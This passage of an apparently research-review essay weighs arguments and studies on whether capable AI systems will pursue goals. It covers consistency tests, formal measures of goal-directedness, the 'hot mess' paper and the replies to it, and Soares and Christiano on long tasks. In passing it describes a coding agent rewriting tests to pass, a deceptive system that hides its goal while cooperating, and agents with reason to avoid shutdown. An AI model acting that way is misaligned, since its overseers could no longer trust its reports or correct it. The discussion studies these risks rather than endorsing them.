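Graham and colleagues also note that a consistent speaker may give different answers if a question is ambiguous or the speaker doesn't care about the answer. They wrote 175 questions meant to avoid both problems, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 group the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 further trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4 and gave five incompatible accounts of who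 it was.

Current models thus rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. But developers train models to give particular answers to many of these questions. Consistency also isn't enough for a system to have a goal, since a program that replies ATTITUDE to everything never contradicts itself.

### Measuring goals directly

*Agents and Devices* (2018) tries to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation by comparing two ways of predicting a system's behavior. One treats the system as a "device" that follows a rule for converting inputs into outputs, and the other treats it as an "agent" that chooses whatever outputs serve some goal. Each explanation's score is the probability it gave to the observed behavior, averaged over all the rules or goals it allows. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the system is an agent.

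Suppose someone walks across a grid of 100 squares, and at every step two of the four directions lead toward a certain square. If the walker always takes one of those two, the goal explanation, that they are heading for that square, gives each step a probability of 1/2. A device explanation that can do no better than chance gives it 1/4. After 20 steps, the route is about a million times more probable under the goal explanation. The goal could have been any of the 100 squares, so we divide by 100, which leaves the goal explanation ahead by about 10,000 to 1. But if the walker goes straight and turns right at every wall, a simple device rule predicts the route better than any destination does.

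The method needs behavior that distinguishes one goal from another. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the method to trained networks in a grid world. It also describes a network that learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had predicted the same moves throughout training. Hägele and colleagues would count this failure as bias because the mistake was consistent.

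*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how much a goal helps us predict a system's behavior. It assumes that the system achieves a certain average utility and is otherwise as random as possible, using whichever level of utility predicts best. The score is the improvement over random guessing. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. That mouse scores 0.28 bits per choice, where a bit is the information in one fair coin toss. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from reliably thwarting it.

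If the mouse always turns left, it scores 0 bits for the goal of getting cheese but 1 bit for the goal of being on the left. So this measure, too, is informative only if the candidate goals are few and simple, or if someone names them before watching the mouse.

Both measures are easiest to apply in small artificial worlds, where one can list the possible goals and calculate the best actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends this kind of test to a language model. It compares the model's actions with the best possible ones, changes the environment to see whether the behavior still serves the goal, and checks the model's internal activity for information about the task.

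Other researchers have tried to infer utility functions from language models' choices, and Graham and colleagues review several of these studies. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues offered models thousands of choices between two outcomes and found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In 2026, Elena Ajayi and colleagues tested such functions by improving one of the options. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B, but models at every level of ability often did not. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman found that the preferences models state do not predict how they behave on real tasks. So a utility function that fits one set of these models' choices may predict another set poorly.

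## Does any of this show that capable AI will not be goal-directed?

Even if today's language models lack stable preferences, more capable systems might have them. Two arguments for doubting that more capable systems will think like agents or pursue goals are based on the mathematics of dynamical systems. The main argument that they will pursue goals is based instead on what it takes to finish a long task.

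### A method that works some of the time

Branwen argued that a network might learn to think like an agent because a single method, finding the course of events that minimizes some quantity, predicts rivers, planets and evolution. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* replies that many systems have no variational principle, and that finding one usually requires already understanding the system. It rightly objects to Branwen's word "universally", since friction alone rules out the usual kind of action.

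But a network could benefit from a general method that works for only some systems. Suppose it has to predict 100 kinds of system, and learning a separate method for each would take 1 unit of capacity per kind. A general method takes 30 units, plus 0.2 units for each kind it covers. If it covers 60 kinds, the network uses 42 units on those and 40 on the rest, for a total of 82 instead of 100. The general method saves capacity if it covers at least 38 kinds.

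The reply's other objection is more serious. If working out the right quantity took 1 unit for each new system, the general method would never be worth learning, however many systems it covered. It takes roughly that much for Douglas's pair of equations, but less for light or for water on a map, where a few words specify the quantity. Branwen's inference therefore depends on how many systems in the training data are easy cases, and neither his argument nor the reply includes any measurements.

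The reply also exaggerates how often variational reasoning fails. In one of its examples, two hard balls collide, and the motion before and after the collision is considered separately. The action would then still be stationary if a ball bounced off in the wrong direction. But if we also vary the point of impact, the action is stationary only when the ball bounces off in the right direction. Suppose a ball of mass 1 goes from (0, 1) to (2, 1) in 2 units of time, bouncing off a wall along the x axis halfway through. If it hits the wall at x = 1, where the two angles are equal, the action is 2, and moving the point of impact by 0.1 changes the action by only 0.01. If it hits at x = 0.5, moving the point of impact 0.1 toward the middle changes the action by 0.09.

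The reply makes a better point when it distinguishes predicting a path from choosing what to do. Suppose x is the difference between a room's temperature and the right one, u is the rate at which a controller changes it, and the penalty per unit of time is x² + u². At any moment, doing nothing gives the smallest immediate penalty. But if x starts at 1, a controller that never acts adds 1 unit of penalty per unit of time forever. The best rule is u = −x, which gives a total penalty of 1, and finding it requires considering how present actions affect later temperatures. The two kinds of problem overlap, since writing u as the rate of change of x turns this example into an ordinary variational problem. But a network that only predicts paths never has to consider the effects of its own actions.

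### Modeling an agent and being one

Branwen also holds that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent "just is an agent". This is plausible when the simulation controls something. For example, a simulated chess master wins real games if someone plays its moves. Similarly, the language model in SayCan learned from text about people fetching things, and the robot it directs fetches a can of Coke.

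However, a chess program models its opponent as trying to beat it, without trying to lose. A network that predicts a river's course by calculating how the water could lose height needn't have any tendency to lower water. In Branwen's recipe, the quantity is an input that changes with each problem. A network that learned the recipe would be good at working out how to achieve things, but that wouldn't give it a lasting goal of its own.

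Besides variational principles, Branwen considers training a network on Turing machines, simple abstract computers that follow rules for marking a tape. He thinks a single machine running random programs probably wouldn't teach the network agency, because the programs don't maximize anything. With many different machines, the network would have to infer each one's rules from its behavior. He asks whether this is the most rudimentary form of understanding another mind, and answers "Maybe." But if inferring any rule counts as a step toward agency, agency in this sense is very different from pursuing a goal.

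The dispute matters most to developers who hope that filtering training data will keep a model from becoming an agent. Even if the reply is right about rivers, models trained on human writing could learn to imitate agents.

### How rare are optimizers?

The other mathematical argument comes from Hägele and colleagues, who measured how language models' errors vary between attempts. They write that systems optimizing a fixed loss are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, and that we should not expect AI to act as an optimizer without considerable effort. In their revised summary, they add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

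A set has *measure zero* if it takes up no room in the space around it, like a line on a dartboard. A dart has some chance of landing in a strip one millimeter wide around the line, but that chance shrinks to zero as the strip narrows.

Flows in the plane are a similar example. Suppose x changes at the rate ax + by and y at the rate cx + dy, with a, b, c and d drawn at random between −1 and 1. With ordinary distances, the flow is the slope of a potential only if b equals c, which has probability zero. With a thousand variables, 499,500 pairs of coefficients would have to match.

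But optimizers in other senses are common among the same flows. A quarter of them converge on the center from every starting point, so they have a strict Lyapunov function and pass Flint's test for an optimizing system. In about 16 percent of the flows, even a loss chosen in advance, x² + y², falls everywhere except at the center. These shares shrink quickly as the number of variables grows, but they never reach zero.

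If we add a random constant to each equation, the flow almost never comes to rest exactly at the point of lowest loss, but it has some chance of coming to rest within any given distance of it. So the measure-zero claim holds only for perfect optimizers, and an AI system can pursue a goal effectively without being one.

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique, makes a different objection, using a response written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic are also measure zero, but language models do both. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so we can infer little from a system's rarity about whether training will produce it. The critique adds that the leading AI companies are already working hard to build systems that can reliably solve very hard problems over long periods.

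Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, replied that he agreed and that this was the point. He said that almost every useful property takes hard work to train into a system. He expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of the outcomes they are trained to achieve. He thinks the open question is what their remaining failures will look like, because developers work to reduce total error, not the share that comes from inconsistency.

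If so, the rarity of optimizers shows only that goal-directedness takes effort to produce. Developers are making that effort, so this rarity is not a reason to expect capable AI to lack goals.

### How imperfect optimizers fail

Hägele and colleagues have a better reason to expect inconsistent failures, which is that random errors accumulate unless something corrects them. If each step of a task adds a random error of typical size 1, the total error after 100 steps is typically about 10. If the system also removes a tenth of its accumulated error at each step, the typical total levels off at about 2.3. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo what it has done. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that inconsistent errors have at least three mechanisms, which call for different fixes.

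Hägele and colleagues also describe a kind of failure that greater capability would not remove. They divide a model's consistent error into the gap between its behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. A more capable model may close the first gap but not the second. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests, and a more capable agent might do this more reliably. Hägele and colleagues worry that such failures would come to dominate wherever the training objective is poorly specified. Their framework therefore allows for capable systems that consistently pursue the wrong goal.

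One objection in the critique is that the framework assumes systems will not deliberately deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as consistent error. That is true once the system acts against its developers. But while it is still cooperating, its only visible errors might be ordinary inconsistent ones, and measurements made then would not reveal its goal.

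### Ranking ostriches and corporations

In a 2023 survey, Sohl-Dickstein tested his idea that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranking coherence were told to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behavior, how well that behavior fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

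The more intelligent creatures, institutions and AI models tended to rank as less coherent. Hägele and colleagues present these rankings and their own experiments as evidence for the same idea.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and suggested another explanation for the result: people may understand less of a crow's behavior than of a sea anemone's, and so mistake the crow's sensible actions for incoherent ones.

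Readers of his essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, raised further objections. One was that people chose institutions for the list because they were well known, and both intelligence and coherence help an institution become well known. Suppose half of all institutions are intelligent, half are coherent, and the two qualities are unrelated. If an institution needs at least one of them to become famous, every unintelligent institution on the list will be coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones will be. The negative relationship between intelligence and coherence would come entirely from how people chose the list.

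The reader who made this objection also compared an oak tree with a rat. If each is in a box with a lever that dispenses water, a thirsty rat may learn to press the lever, but the oak will not. The rat is therefore more goal-directed in the sense used here, which is that a fairly simple objective also predicts behavior in new circumstances. Raters may still call the oak more coherent because its usual behavior is simple to describe.

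Even if smarter entities are less coherent, they may not be less effective. One reader pointed out that people are less coherent than amoebas but kill huge numbers of them with bleach, often without noticing. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If the total grows tenfold while the fraction halves, effective capability grows fivefold. Developers and customers select for effective capability, so they favor systems that are coherent enough to be useful.

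### The argument from competence

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues that finishing long tasks and acting as if one has goals are nearly the same thing. He says that an AI system "wants" an outcome, in a purely behavioral sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. For example, we might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

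In a complicated world, a system can't plan for every obstacle in advance. If a project has ten points at which any of three things might happen, a complete plan has to cover 59,049 sequences of events. Responding to events as they happen is much easier, but it leads to success only if the system keeps pursuing the same goal.

This is robust convergence, as Flint defines it, and it requires neither a potential nor a complete utility function. A programmer may throw away a day's work and start again, so an obvious measure of progress can fall before the program is finished. The programmer needs to prefer a working program to a broken one, but doesn't need a preference between two ways of writing it. Friction, circulating motion and gaps in preferences are compatible with this kind of goal-directedness.

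AI systems have improved quickly at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that this length was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

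*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

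Progress is slower where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models).

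The length of a task is related to how many obstacles an agent overcame, though it doesn't measure them directly. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of its steps and can never recover from one. It would finish a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Success at much longer tasks requires far fewer mistakes, better recovery or both. Code rarely works the first time, so an agent that spends a long time writing software has to keep returning to its target after setbacks. This is good evidence that current agents are goal-directed within a task, at least where they can check their own progress.

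### One goal or many?

An agent that finishes every task it gets may adopt a new goal each time. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised this objection to Soares. A system that proposes good strategies for achieving X when asked for X may do the same for Y, in which case people can control what it "wants" by changing the request. Christiano argues that the usual case for AI risk requires goals that people cannot control or reliably test for. Working around obstacles to an assigned task does not show that an agent has such goals.

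Developers might also get an AI system to complete long projects without giving it a long-term goal. Suppose a system works on a project for six months, and people rate each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. The system might learn to take actions that reviewers approve of, without aiming for the project to succeed. It is uncertain whether a system trained this way could compete with one trained on final results, but training on results that take months to arrive is expensive.

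The best argument for a lasting goal is that a system trained to earn high reward on thousands of different tasks may come to pursue something they all have in common, such as the reward itself. Christiano considers this more likely than Soares's version of the argument, and expects the tendency to grow as models become more capable. Soares adds that the lasting goal needn't be the one the developers chose. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they came to want things like food and friendship, and later invented birth control. A system with a similar mixture of goals could perform well in training and then use the same skills to get around anyone who tried to shut it down.

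We can't tell which side is right from success at assigned tasks. An agent that sincerely adopts each new goal and an agent that completes tasks only to earn reward will both finish the work, and they may behave differently only when doing the task and earning the reward require different actions. The evidence from long tasks is therefore much stronger for goal-directedness within a task than for a single goal across tasks.

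Even a temporary goal can give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. If an agent has a week to finish a project, a shutdown on Wednesday would get in the way, whether or not the agent will care about the project next month. But as a reviewer of Soares's essay points out, an agent can also want to act with integrity, and that desire can be strong enough to prevail when it conflicts with finishing the task.

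Friction, hysteresis, rotation and cycling among agents do count against some claims about AI, but those claims are narrower than the claim that capable systems will pursue goals:

| | Defeats | Weakens | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | The usual form of stationary action covers every physical system, so a network could use it for all of them | Networks trained on physical data will learn to think like agents because one shortcut covers so many systems | AI systems can reach targets despite obstacles |
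| Hysteresis | The training objective alone determines which solution a network reaches | Developers can predict a model's goals without knowing the order of its training | The trained model has goals |
| Rotation | Training always follows the slope of a single loss | Capable systems must have preferences that fit one simple ranking | A system can pursue a goal even if its training or internal activity circulates |
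| Cycling among agents | Learners that each pursue a goal must settle into an equilibrium or share a group objective | Training systems against each other steadily improves them | Each member of the group pursues its own goal |
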